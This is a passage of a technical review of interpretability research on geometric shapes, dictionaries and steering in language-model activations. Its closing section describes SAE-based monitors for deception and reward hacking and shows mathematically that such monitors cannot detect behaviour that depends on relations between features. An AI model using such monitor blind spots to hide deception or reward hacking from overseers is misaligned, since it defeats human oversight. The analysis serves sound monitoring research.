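Co-occurrence can't explain the circles in networks that learned to add modulo 113, because their training data contained every number equally often, with no tendency for particular numbers to appear together. Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat". A value-coding feature stores a number that a linear map can read, such as a city's latitude or the cosine of an angle. Presence-coding features form a shape only if they are correlated and the network is short of capacity, whereas value-coding features form one because the values themselves have a shape, as when cities plotted by latitude and longitude form a map.

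To test value coding, Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add modulo 113 and another to identify which of eight compass directions leads from one US city to another. No pair of numbers or cities appeared more than once, so the training data had no correlations for the networks to pick up. In the city network, a linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities held out from its training with an $R^2$ of 0.98. They then split the learned vectors into the directions that encode coordinates, for cities, or sines and cosines, for numbers, and the remaining directions.

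| Part of the vectors left in place | City directions correct | Sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except those directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

This is strong evidence that both networks calculate with the value-coding directions, because those directions are fewer than a tenth of the dimensions. For the cities, it also favors dictionaries, since the "shape" is just two straight coordinates. The circle is harder for dictionaries because doubling a cosine of 0.5 gives 1, which belongs to a different angle and isn't a stronger version of the same one. Prieto and colleagues think value-coding features may be an exception to the rule that scaling a feature makes it more intense. Olah's version of the rule still holds, because it scales the sine and cosine together.

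One suggested test is whether a shape matches what occurs together in the data. In a small network trained on artificial sums, this works well to separate shapes the network uses from shapes that only reflect its data. In a language model it often won't, because the same order appears in the text and is useful for the task. Numbers in text repeat with a period of ten, and Llama 3.1 8B adds using circles with that period. The month circle closely matches co-occurrence, and language models still read the starting month from it, even if Llama then does the addition elsewhere. Knowing that a shape came from the data therefore doesn't tell us whether the model uses it.

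### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend ordinary features more directly. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list. They prove that if these features occur in rich enough combinations, no other list can describe every input exactly with fewer features at a time, and any shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many, which justifies calling the original features atomic. They also prove that a small SAE trained with the right sparsity recovers the most common atomic features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them.

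This predicts that features persist as SAEs grow, rather than keep splitting. Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Around 70% of the features in 4,096-feature SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Some broad features, such as one for words that start with "a", got worse in medium-sized SAEs and recovered in the largest.

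To study manifolds, they then gave one model all 366 dates, from "January 1" to "December 31", and picked twelve month-related features from its largest SAE. They discarded the atoms, keeping only how strongly each feature fired on each date. Principal components of these twelve numbers still showed a manifold like the one in the full vectors. Eight features gave the same result for 374 colours. The firing patterns must therefore contain the order of the dates, most likely because the features for neighbouring months both fire near the boundary between them. If each feature fired only within its own month, and all fired equally strongly, the months would be equally far apart and would not form a ring.

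That weakens Apollo Research's thought experiment, in which a copy of the model has the same features firing on the same inputs but puts their vectors in the wrong places. Someone who studied how the features fire together could recover much of the calendar without knowing where the vectors point. The result is still consistent with tiling. The practical problem also remains, because Peng and colleagues chose the twelve features by hand, knowing what they were looking for.

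Their uniqueness theorem also doesn't cover a curve tiled by features, because it requires every combination of $K$ features to occur, with freely varying strengths. On a tiled month circle, the features for January and July never fire together, so the condition fails, and a dictionary with all its month atoms rotated by 10 degrees is just as good. Atomic features could exist for most concepts while the division of a curve stays arbitrary, and the roughly 30% of features without a match in every larger SAE are consistent with this. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models and suggest trying the residual stream next.

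### Neurons as the units

Another rival to the geometric view uses no learned dictionary. Researchers turned to dictionaries because individual neurons in the MLP layers seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. The essay considers a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a "pole". From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs.

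In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that removing the weakest 92% of a related model's neuron activations on each pass raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Research agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to tell apart random text and passages where a neuron fired, with 95% accuracy. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do.

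Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, so its output is consistent even though its inputs seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

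The number of neurons involved is still very large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models with the same limit on the loss. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a perfect label, a reader would need some way to summarise what they do together.

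A shape can be that summary, so the two views conflict less than they appear to. For example, each of the 28 neurons that Llama uses for addition has a describable job, and together they write to circles. The label "fires when the hour is a multiple of five" can be correct for a neuron and still leave out the circle. Neurons also exist only in the MLPs, whereas the comparison between character count and line width happens in attention heads.

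There is better evidence that a purely geometric description leaves something out. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared hidden states in 12 language models by matching each coordinate in one model to the most similar coordinate in another. They then rotated one model's space at random, which changes the coordinates but keeps every distance, and therefore every shape. The average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs of models. Rotation also weakened the match with human brain scans and with linguistic features. The best possible rotation did much better than the original coordinates. Individual axes therefore carry some meaning beyond the shapes, but they are far from the natural units of everything in the space.

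### Along the curve or straight across

Experiments that change activations might show whether a model uses a shape, which arguments about the shape's origin can't do. In the most systematic attempt, Wurgaft and colleagues compared curved and straight paths at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays, months, letters and ages.

If $\mathbf{s}(u)$ is the activation at position $u$ on the curve through the averages, the two paths from $\mathbf{h}_0$ to $\mathbf{h}_1$ are

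$$(1-t)\,\mathbf{h}_0+t\,\mathbf{h}_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{s}\big((1-t)\,u_0+t\,u_1\big),$$

with $t$ running from 0 to 1. They inserted 50 points from each path into the model and recorded the answer probabilities.

They also fitted a second curve, through the average probabilities that the model produces for each answer without interference. To measure how unnatural a steered output $p$ is, they took its distance from the nearest distribution $q$ on this curve,

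$$-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i},$$

which is zero if the two are identical, and averaged it along the path.

Finally, they worked backwards from a chosen path along the curve of outputs, searching for activations that would produce it. They did not constrain the search to stay near the activation curve. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that the activations they found lay exactly on the activation curve.

| Task | Deviation along the curve | Deviation in a straight line | $R^2$ of the backward search | $R^2$ of a straight line |
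|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Following the curve kept the outputs nearly three times closer to natural ones. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same advantage for a grid of words that the model had learned from its prompt. They fitted a curved sheet in this case, and moving along one of its two coordinates changed the row but barely changed the column. They conclude that researchers who steer models should look for the right geometry instead of the right direction.

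This is convincing as advice on steering but weaker as evidence that the model uses the shape, because the researchers drew the curve through the average activation for every answer in order. Suppose the model stored the 26 letters in 26 perpendicular directions, so that their arrangement did not reflect alphabetical order. A path through them in alphabetical order would still make the output pass from C to D to E, and a straight line from C to Q would still skip the letters between, so the comparison would still favour the curve.

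The same problem affects their finding that distances along the activation curve correlate with distances along the output curve, at 0.89 for months and 0.99 or more for the other tasks. In the example with 26 perpendicular directions, both distances would count the letters between two points, so the correlation would also be close to 1. The straight-line distances between activations are more informative, because perpendicular letters would all be equally far apart. In Llama, the straight-line distances do correlate with distances along the output curve, at between 0.36 for ages and 0.89 for weekdays, so the activations do have some order.

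The backward search is better evidence. Many different activations could make the model answer "Friday", and nothing forced the search to find ones near the average. But it ran inside a 32-dimensional subspace that the researchers had chosen from natural activations, and layer 28 of 32 is close to the output, where activations have to resemble the probabilities they are about to produce. In Gupta and colleagues' test at layer 2, the response went up in steps, which is a reason not to extend the result to earlier layers. Comparing the curve with straight segments between neighbouring averages would also help. If the segments steered equally well, the curve would add nothing beyond a list of values and their neighbours.

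### Arcs, waves and flexible maps

Seeing a curve in a plot of principal components is even weaker evidence. Suppose that a network stores a range of ordered values, such as ages, so that each resembles its neighbours and the resemblance fades smoothly with distance. The leading component will roughly follow half a wave across the range and the next a full wave. If $\theta$ runs from 0 to 180 degrees over the range, these are $\cos\theta$ and $\cos2\theta$, apart from their scale. Because

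$$\cos2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1,$$

plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Almost any quantity whose neighbouring values look alike will therefore appear as an arch, whether or not the network does anything with it. The raw word lists behind Prieto and colleagues' month circle contained no network at all.

Fitting a map to a shape carries the opposite risk of creating a shape that wasn't there. Seven points in general position span six dimensions, and a linear map with a constant can send them to any seven places in a plane. So seven weekday averages can be laid out as a perfect circle in calendar order or, just as well, in alphabetical order. The evidence that models read the starting day from a circle therefore has to come from interventions, not from how well a probe fits. A good fit is much stronger evidence when there are hundreds of values and the map is tested on values it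 has not seen.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives and estimating its uncertainty. For a manifold, the obvious comparisons are an untrained network, a shuffled order of values and a rival shape with the same number of free parameters.

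### Control without use

An intervention can also change behaviour through a feature that the model doesn't normally rely on. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on names the model doesn't recognise. Pushing this feature hard raised the share of questions about unknown things that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting it to a high value from its normal range changed the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

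They recommend three tests at values that occur naturally, using pairs of inputs of which only one shows the behaviour:

- Installation copies the feature's value from the input that shows the behaviour into the one that doesn't.
- Removal copies the value in the other direction.
- Rescue disrupts the model at an earlier layer, then restores only this feature and measures how much of the behaviour returns.

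Each score is a fraction of the full effect, so 1 means that the feature accounts for all of it.

| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 features for singular and plural verbs, in Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Direction for known and unknown names, in Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Direction for known and unknown names, in Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| SAE feature for unknown names, in Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |

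Only the verb features pass all three tests. The Llama direction is nearly enough to produce the behaviour, but removing it at that point has little effect, perhaps because other components carry the same information. A low removal score therefore doesn't prove that a feature is unused. Che and Li's results also depended on how they wrote a value into the model. When they matched the requested SAE activations more exactly, installation and rescue scores for the verb features fell, because later layers read the residual stream, not the SAE.

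By this standard, Feucht and colleagues' test of enlarging Llama's base-ten circles to ten times their natural radius shows that the circles can control the model's output, but not that the model normally uses them. Their exchanges of natural activations between sums and month questions don't have this weakness. Manifold steering also keeps activations close to natural values, but it only sets them to those values and doesn't show how the model performs without the curve.

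Natural values are not a complete safeguard either. Che and Li cite a problem that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024, in which exchanging part of an activation turns on a dormant pathway. Suppose that one coordinate follows the concept but has no effect on the output, while another affects the output but is normally zero. A base input is at $(0,0)$ and a source input is at $(1,0)$. Exchanging the component along the diagonal between the two coordinates moves the base to $(0.5,0.5)$. The output changes, so the diagonal seems to be where the model stores the concept, although the model uses neither coordinate for it. According to Che and Li, this illusion arises inside MLPs, and Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to it.

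### What would show that a shape is used

A model uses a shape in its computation if some part of the model applies one rule to all the points on it. Evidence for this must be something that the rule predicts and a table of separate values does not. Moving an activation from one value's average to another's often doesn't provide such evidence. Rotating August's point by 30 degrees on an ideal month circle puts it on September's, so the model's answer will move forward a month whether the model adds by rotation or looks up the answer in a table.

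The weights provide better evidence. In the line-breaking heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same matrices shift every character count by the same few characters. A rule for the whole curve requires this uniform shift, and there would be no reason to expect it if the 150 values were unrelated. In an MLP, the corresponding evidence would be neurons that compute the products in the addition formulas, with too few of these neurons to implement a lookup table. For a stricter test, researchers could estimate the rule from some values and use it to predict how the weights treat the rest.

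Where the quantity is continuous, testing activations between those of known values can help show whether the model uses the shape. If the model rotates a circle, an activation halfway between two inputs should lead to one halfway between their answers, at an early layer and not just near the output. A response that changes in steps would suggest that the model handles the values separately. Mistakes can also help distinguish these explanations. Llama failed more often on sums that run past December, which is evidence against it rotating the month circle.

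These effects still have to appear at natural strengths. Removing the structure should damage the calculation, and restoring the structure after an earlier disruption should bring the calculation back. Random subspaces, shuffled orders and simpler shapes should serve as controls. Unless the model's answers also change according to the rule that the shape predicts, these results would show only that the model needs the information in a subspace.

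## Methods that recover the whole shape

Researchers have to find a shape before they can test whether a model uses it. They have mostly found shapes by starting from a variable they already knew, such as the month or the number of characters in a line. To find shapes that nobody has thought of, they need methods that work from the activations, or from a dictionary, without a list of values. Some researchers group the features of existing dictionaries, while others train new kinds of dictionary whose basic unit spans more than one direction.

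### Grouping features by when they fire

Engels and colleagues found weekday and month circles by clustering atoms that point in similar directions, but atoms that belong to the same shape can point in very different directions. For example, a feature for the 1980s need not point in a similar direction to one for years ending in 7.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore group features by when they fire. Counting how often features fire together can also mislead, because two features may do so only because their topics often appear on the same page, and a feature that is almost always active fires together with everything. To correct for both problems, they use the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets.

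They record only whether each atom is active ($s_i=+1$) or not ($s_i=-1$), and model the probability of a whole pattern as

$$p(\mathbf{s})\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often atom $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how atoms $i$ and $j$ depend on each other once the state of every other atom is known. For example, features for January and for ski resorts may often fire together in texts about winter. If a "winter" feature accounts for this, the coupling between the other two is close to zero. (If the dictionary has no such feature, the coupling can remain.)

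The formula also gives the odds that one atom is active, given all the others:

$$\log\frac{p(s_i=+1\mid\text{rest})}{p(s_i=-1\mid\text{rest})}=2h_i+2\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}s_j .$$

Switching atom $j$ on adds $4J_{ij}$ to the log-odds that atom $i$ is on. A coupling of 0.5 therefore multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by the same factor. Bhalla and colleagues fit the couplings with the second formula because the first would require a sum over every possible pattern of active atoms.

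The signs of the couplings depend on how the dictionary represents the shape. If a few atoms capture the whole shape, they fire together and their couplings are positive. If each atom covers its own stretch, the couplings are negative because, for example, the January atom is silent when the July atom fires. Dilution gives a mixture of signs. A standard clustering algorithm then groups atoms with strong couplings of either sign. Bhalla and colleagues check each group for a sharp drop in the variance explained by successive principal components, which would show that the group's activity fills only a few dimensions.

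One way to see the shape is to project the model's activations onto the space that the group's atoms span. For weekdays and colours, this showed the continuous shape better than the group's own reconstruction did. But the projection uses the original activations, so it can also show structure that the group's features don't encode.

Features can have negative couplings without forming a curve, as features for different programming languages do. A TopK SAE also lets only a fixed number of atoms fire at once, which can make even unrelated features look mutually exclusive. A group found from these couplings is therefore only a candidate manifold and still needs inspection.

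### What the grouping found

Bhalla and colleagues first tried the method on their 48 artificial manifolds, where they knew the right answer. The groups matched the manifolds best when the SAE had about 8 to 16 active atoms, more than the four that gave the best capture.

They then compared five measures of similarity on an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B:

- the cosine similarity of the atoms
- the probability that one feature fires, given that the other does
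- the correlation between the features' strengths
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two features fire together with how often they would by chance
- the Ising couplings

One test used the three best features each for colours, weekdays and temperature, and checked whether each measure separated the three sets. The Ising couplings and the conditional probability separated them most cleanly, while cosine similarity and correlation failed. The test is very small, with only nine features, and it gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to the much simpler conditional probability.

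Bhalla and colleagues ran the full pipeline, which needs no labels, on an SAE with 32,768 atoms. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which they had already studied with labelled data. The method is meant to find shapes that researchers have not looked for, and it found one that represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They did not intervene on this new group, so it is unknown whether the model uses it. They also do not report how many of the other groups had a clear shape.

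Bhalla and colleagues themselves call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution". Many features respond to several unrelated things, which blurs the couplings. Their theory also predicts that groups will be hardest to separate under dilution, the regime in which they found most trained SAEs. Goodfire also doubts that grouping after training is the most efficient approach. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) say they tried atom correlations and Ising-style couplings on SAEs for image models, "but without great success".

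### Landmarks instead of directions

The other approach changes the dictionary. Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder, SpaDE, in which each feature responds to distance from a point, so it can pick out a cluster that no flat boundary separates from the rest. The encoder turns the distances into nonnegative weights that sum to one, most of them zero, so the reconstruction is a weighted average of a few landmarks.

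Landmarks can follow a curve closely, but a language model's activation usually contains many concepts at once. Suppose a month and a weekday each add a vector. If every landmark has to lie close to a real activation, each combination, such as "a Monday in May", needs its own landmark, which makes 84 for 12 months and 7 weekdays. An ordinary dictionary needs only 19 atoms, one for each month and one for each weekday. Bhalla and colleagues prove that landmarks of this kind can't lie close to the month circle itself, so no subset of them represents the months alone.

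The proof depends on landmarks staying near the data. The sum of the May and Monday vectors lies halfway between twice the May vector and twice the Monday vector, so landmarks further out could in principle keep the concepts apart. But with 50 concepts active at equal weight, each landmark would have to lie 50 times as far out as its concept. On Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for the ordinary SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained.

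*From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a related method, which divides activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of local variation. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, it often steered the models better than SAEs did. The method's statistical model assumes that each activation comes from one region. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on artificial sums of several shapes, and it recovered only 38% of the variance of the individual shapes. Adding up the regions' contributions instead of averaging them raised this to 88%, which suggests that averaging caused most of the error.

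### Switching on directions in blocks

Fel and colleagues keep the sum but enlarge its parts. Their block-sparse featurizer assumes that an activation is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional subspaces. Each feature is a block of $b$ directions, with $b$ coordinates in place of a single strength:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\sum_{g\in S}\big(z_{g1}\mathbf{d}_{g1}+\dots+z_{gb}\mathbf{d}_{gb}\big).$$

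Here $S$ is the set of active blocks. For each activation, the encoder computes the coordinates for every block, keeps the $k$ blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest, and sets the others to zero. Sparsity applies to whole blocks, so a block can use all its coordinates at once without penalty.

The months need only one block, with directions $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$. The coordinates can be negative, so the pair $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ can represent every point on the circle. The pair's length, which is 1 at every angle, indicates that a month is present, and its angle indicates which month. One version of the featurizer replaces the limit on the number of active blocks with a penalty on these lengths. For the circle, that penalty is 1, the lower bound that an ordinary SAE only approaches as it adds atoms, so tiling the circle would not reduce it.

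In their test with artificial sums, single blocks recovered 93–97% of a shape's variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. Jerpelea and Ananthram ran a similar test with 64 straight features and 64 curved ones, with four active at a time. They also tested the SAE with its atoms grouped after training. The scores are the average $R^2$ for each feature.

| Method | Features occur independently | Features are correlated |
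|---|---|---|
| SAE, no grouping | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, atoms grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, atoms grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Partial correlation, like the Ising model, controls for all the other atoms, and it held up much better than ValuePCA when features were correlated. This result is better evidence for the idea behind the Ising pipeline than the comparison of nine features is. But blocks did better than either form of grouping, and correlations between features didn't affect them.

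Fel and colleagues also measured how many bits it takes to describe an activation. Identifying which 10 of 1,000 three-direction blocks are active takes about 78 bits, while identifying 30 individually chosen atoms out of 3,000 takes about 239. Larger blocks need more bits for their coordinates, so some intermediate block size gives the shortest description. In DINOv3, an image model from Meta, the best size was two to four directions. Blocks of 16 directions used only about three of them on average.

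Some of the blocks look like real discoveries. Earlier work on InceptionV1, an older image classifier, had found neurons and SAE features that each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles. A single block covered every angle, and its contribution was mainly a sum of three waves, which repeat once, twice and three times per full turn. The second wave has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which would explain why some of the neurons respond the same way to both. In DINOv3, one block tracked the amount of sunlight on an object and another tracked the amount of shadow, across twelve 3D models.

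### Blocks still split and merge

A block can hold a whole shape, but training doesn't always fit the shape into one block. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten block-sparse featurizers that differed only in their random seed. Every feature ended up in a single block in at least one run, but in other runs some features needed two blocks, and a few could not be recovered even with eight.

Changing the number of blocks didn't help, even when there were as many blocks as features. Allowing more active blocks made the problem worse, and with eight active blocks every feature was split. The two halves usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of the same shape, so either block alone would show a flattened version of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram suspect that two blocks start learning the same feature early on and then specialise in what the other leaves out, but they say they don't fully understand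 it.

Their remedy makes overlapping blocks compete. The block that responds more strongly to an input excludes the other for that input. If the overlap grows large enough, the block with more wins permanently excludes the other. This raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

Blocks can also be too large. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw a single block represent as many as three unrelated straight features. They tried to prevent this by mixing one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks, but none of the four selection rules they tested worked. In some cases the large blocks were selected nearly every time, and in others the small ones were. On real image models, they found most features still spread over several blocks.

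Object labels can help train the blocks. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) used outlines of objects in photographs to choose the blocks' starting directions and guide their training. AI reviewers judged that 93% of pairs of image patches that strongly activated a block shared a specific meaning, compared with 68% for blocks trained with the same labels but without the special starting directions and adaptive loss weights. Part of the benefit extended to kinds of object whose labels were left out. However, a method that needs outlines of known objects is less useful for finding unknown shapes.

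### Blocks in language models

All of these results come from images or artificial data. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language badly, because its structure is more hierarchical and depends on time. The limited evidence so far is more encouraging.

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) trained a similar dictionary on GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, with an extra penalty that shrinks directions a group doesn't need. They prove that, for a single feature that fills a sphere, their loss is lowest when one group holds the whole feature. In Mistral, one group held all twelve months in a ring in calendar order.

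In GPT-2, they compared this dictionary with three types of SAE that had the same number of atoms. The table gives the best SAE score for each measure.

| Measure | Grouped dictionary | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Model's performance preserved by the reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Correct identification of a concept's value, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Share of a concept carried by features other than its main ones (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
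| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

For the second row, each method could use at most six atoms per concept, so the gain is not just from using more directions. However, reconstruction is slightly worse, and the groups are harder to describe in a sentence. One GPT-2 group contained weekdays, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. This may be a useful map of time words or several concepts merged into one. The extra penalty also only partly fitted groups to their features, since groups for one-dimensional features in artificial data still used about four dimensions.

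Another difficulty is that most blocks can go unused. The model card for *bsf_070926*, a less formal attempt at a block-sparse featurizer for the newer model Qwen3 8B, reports that only 362 of its 4,096 blocks were ever active. About eight of those were always on and accounted for roughly half of the total activity. Each block had 64 directions, far more than the other studies used, so these results may reflect poor settings more than a limit of the method.

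### Does steering with blocks work better?

Dalili and Mahdavi removed the month group's subspace from Mistral's activation on prompts where a month should come next. The total probability of month names fell from 86% to 41%, while removing other groups or random directions barely changed it. Adding the group's steering vector on other prompts raised the probability from about 6% to 79%. These results show that the group affects whether the model names a month, but not that a position on the ring determines which month it names.

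Fel and colleagues varied the position inside a block in the image generator SDXL. When they prompted it for a pretzel and set the pretzel block to different values, the image changed from one kind of pretzel to another, and nearby values gave similar images. They show the images but don't compare the results numerically with SAE steering.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) made that comparison in a model that controls a robot arm. The researchers told the robot to pick up one of two objects, then changed as few features as possible to make it reach for the other. "Effect" is the effect of changing only those features in new scenes, as a fraction of the effect of replacing the whole activation.

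| Where they intervened | Three-direction blocks needed | Effect | SAE features needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word for the object | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| The image of the scene | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| The token that produces the action | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

There were fewer blocks than SAE features to inspect at the first two sites, but each block contains three directions. The SAE needed fewer directions at all three sites, and its features also worked better for the image. At the last site, one ordinary feature was practically as good as a block. So blocks make a shorter list of parts, but this test doesn't show that they generally give better control.

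### Products and the order of tokens

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, drop the assumption that a feature detector has to be linear. Their features are quadratic, built from products of two weighted sums of the activation's coordinates:

$$(\mathbf{l}\cdot\mathbf{x})(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x}).$$

Such products can describe a curve by an equation. On the month circle, $(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2+(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2$ is 1 for every month, and 0 for an activation with no component in that plane. No single weighted sum can equal 1 for every month, because it would give opposite values for opposite months. A researcher can also study these polynomials from their weights, without collecting texts that activate them. Dooms and Gauderis present the method as an initial step.

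Two other methods use the order of the tokens. One is Temporal Feature Analysis, the dictionary from Lubana and colleagues that captured layouts learned in the prompt. It separates what the earlier tokens predict from the rest, so a sparse code doesn't have to describe such a layout again at each token. Lubana and colleagues report that it also finds the boundaries between events in a story better than SAEs do.

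Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the ordinary sparse code but train some of its features to respond similarly to neighbouring tokens. This training favours the topic of a passage over the details of each word, so it should help less with a quantity such as the character count, which changes at every token. Neither method treats a whole curve as a single unit, so a researcher may still have to work out which features belong to the same curve.

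### From shapes to operations

The table compares the methods that researchers have tested on known shapes or concepts.

| Method | Needs labels for training? | Language models | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ising grouping | No | Llama 3.1 8B | None on the groups it found |
| SpaDE | No | Llama 3.1 8B | None |
| Regions with local directions | No | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B | Steering |
| Block-sparse featurizers | No | Qwen3 8B | Steering an image generator and a robot model |
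| Dalili and Mahdavi's groups | No | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B | Removing or adding a whole concept |
| Chang and Krutsylo's guided blocks | Yes | None | Only on separate classifiers |

Training requires no labels, but Dalili and Mahdavi used a list of month names to find the month group among thousands. Someone looking for an unknown shape would have no such list. These language models are also small by current standards.

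None of these methods recovers the operation a model performs. A block that holds the months in a ring would be equally correct whether the model rotates the ring or converts August to 8 and adds in base ten, as Llama does. The quadratic features come closest in principle, since the addition formulas consist of products of coordinates. But a quadratic feature can fit the activations even if the network doesn't compute the corresponding product.

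Blocks could still make operations easier to find. An attention score is a product of two linear maps, so the interaction between two blocks reduces to a small matrix. If the character count and line width in Claude 3.5 Haiku each fit into a block of six directions, a boundary head's effect on the two would be a matrix of 36 numbers, and a researcher could check directly whether the head shifts one curve along the other. With ordinary features, the same effect is spread over roughly 100 separate interactions. Jerpelea and Ananthram have begun to use blocks to examine linear maps between the layers of image models but have not yet published detailed results.

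## What a monitor that reads single features cannot see

AI companies already use sparse dictionaries to monitor their models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has a section on large-scale monitoring of the model's internal activations during reinforcement learning. According to *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of that card, the company selected SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, and flagged transcripts in which those features' activations reached the 99th percentile.

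A monitor that reads single features raises an alarm when a labelled feature is unusually active, so it could miss a behaviour that depends on how two features relate. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) argue more generally in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that a search for meaningful feature vectors might overlook relational data. How serious the problem is depends on what triggers the behaviour.

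### Positions, bands and relations

Suppose that a model stores dates on a month circle, and that an SAE covers the circle with eight features, two of which are active for any date. A behaviour could depend on any of three kinds of quantity:

- A position on the curve, such as 10 March. The relative strengths of the two active features give the date, but an alarm on either feature alone would cover about three months.
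- A band of positions, such as any date from February to June. One feature's range might happen to match the band. Otherwise the monitor needs several features, and an alarm on only one of them misses part of the band.
- A relation between two positions, such as whether two dates fall at the same time of year. Any date can be part of a match, so a feature for one date doesn't indicate a match.

A linear readout (a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates) with a threshold can pick out any band on a circle of fixed radius. On a straight coordinate such as latitude, a band in the middle needs two thresholds. Someone who knows which band matters can detect it in either case without much difficulty, but relations are harder to detect.

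### Two angles that may match

Let $a$ and $b$ be two independent angles, each equally likely to be anywhere on its own circle. Suppose that the behaviour depends on $\cos(a-b)$, which is 1 when the angles match and −1 when they are opposite. The activation holds $\cos a$, $\sin a$, $\cos b$ and $\sin b$. Because $\cos(a-b)$ averages zero, its covariance with $\cos a$ is

$$E[\cos(a-b)\cos a]=E[\cos^2 a]\,E[\cos b]+E[\sin a\cos a]\,E[\sin b]=0.$$

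Both terms vanish because $\cos b$ and $\sin b$ average to zero. The other three coordinates give the same result, so no linear readout of the four correlates with the match. The best linear prediction is therefore the same for every input.

Using the SAE's features in place of the coordinates doesn't help. For any fixed $a$, the angle $b$ still takes every value equally often, so $\cos(a-b)$ averages zero. This makes $\cos(a-b)$ uncorrelated with any function of $a$ alone, any function of $b$ alone, and any sum of the two. It is therefore uncorrelated with every weighted sum of features that each respond to one circle, however finely they tile it.

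Products of coordinates from the two circles do predict the match:

$$\cos(a-b)=\cos a\cos b+\sin a\sin b.$$

Either product alone explains half the variance, and their sum explains all of it.

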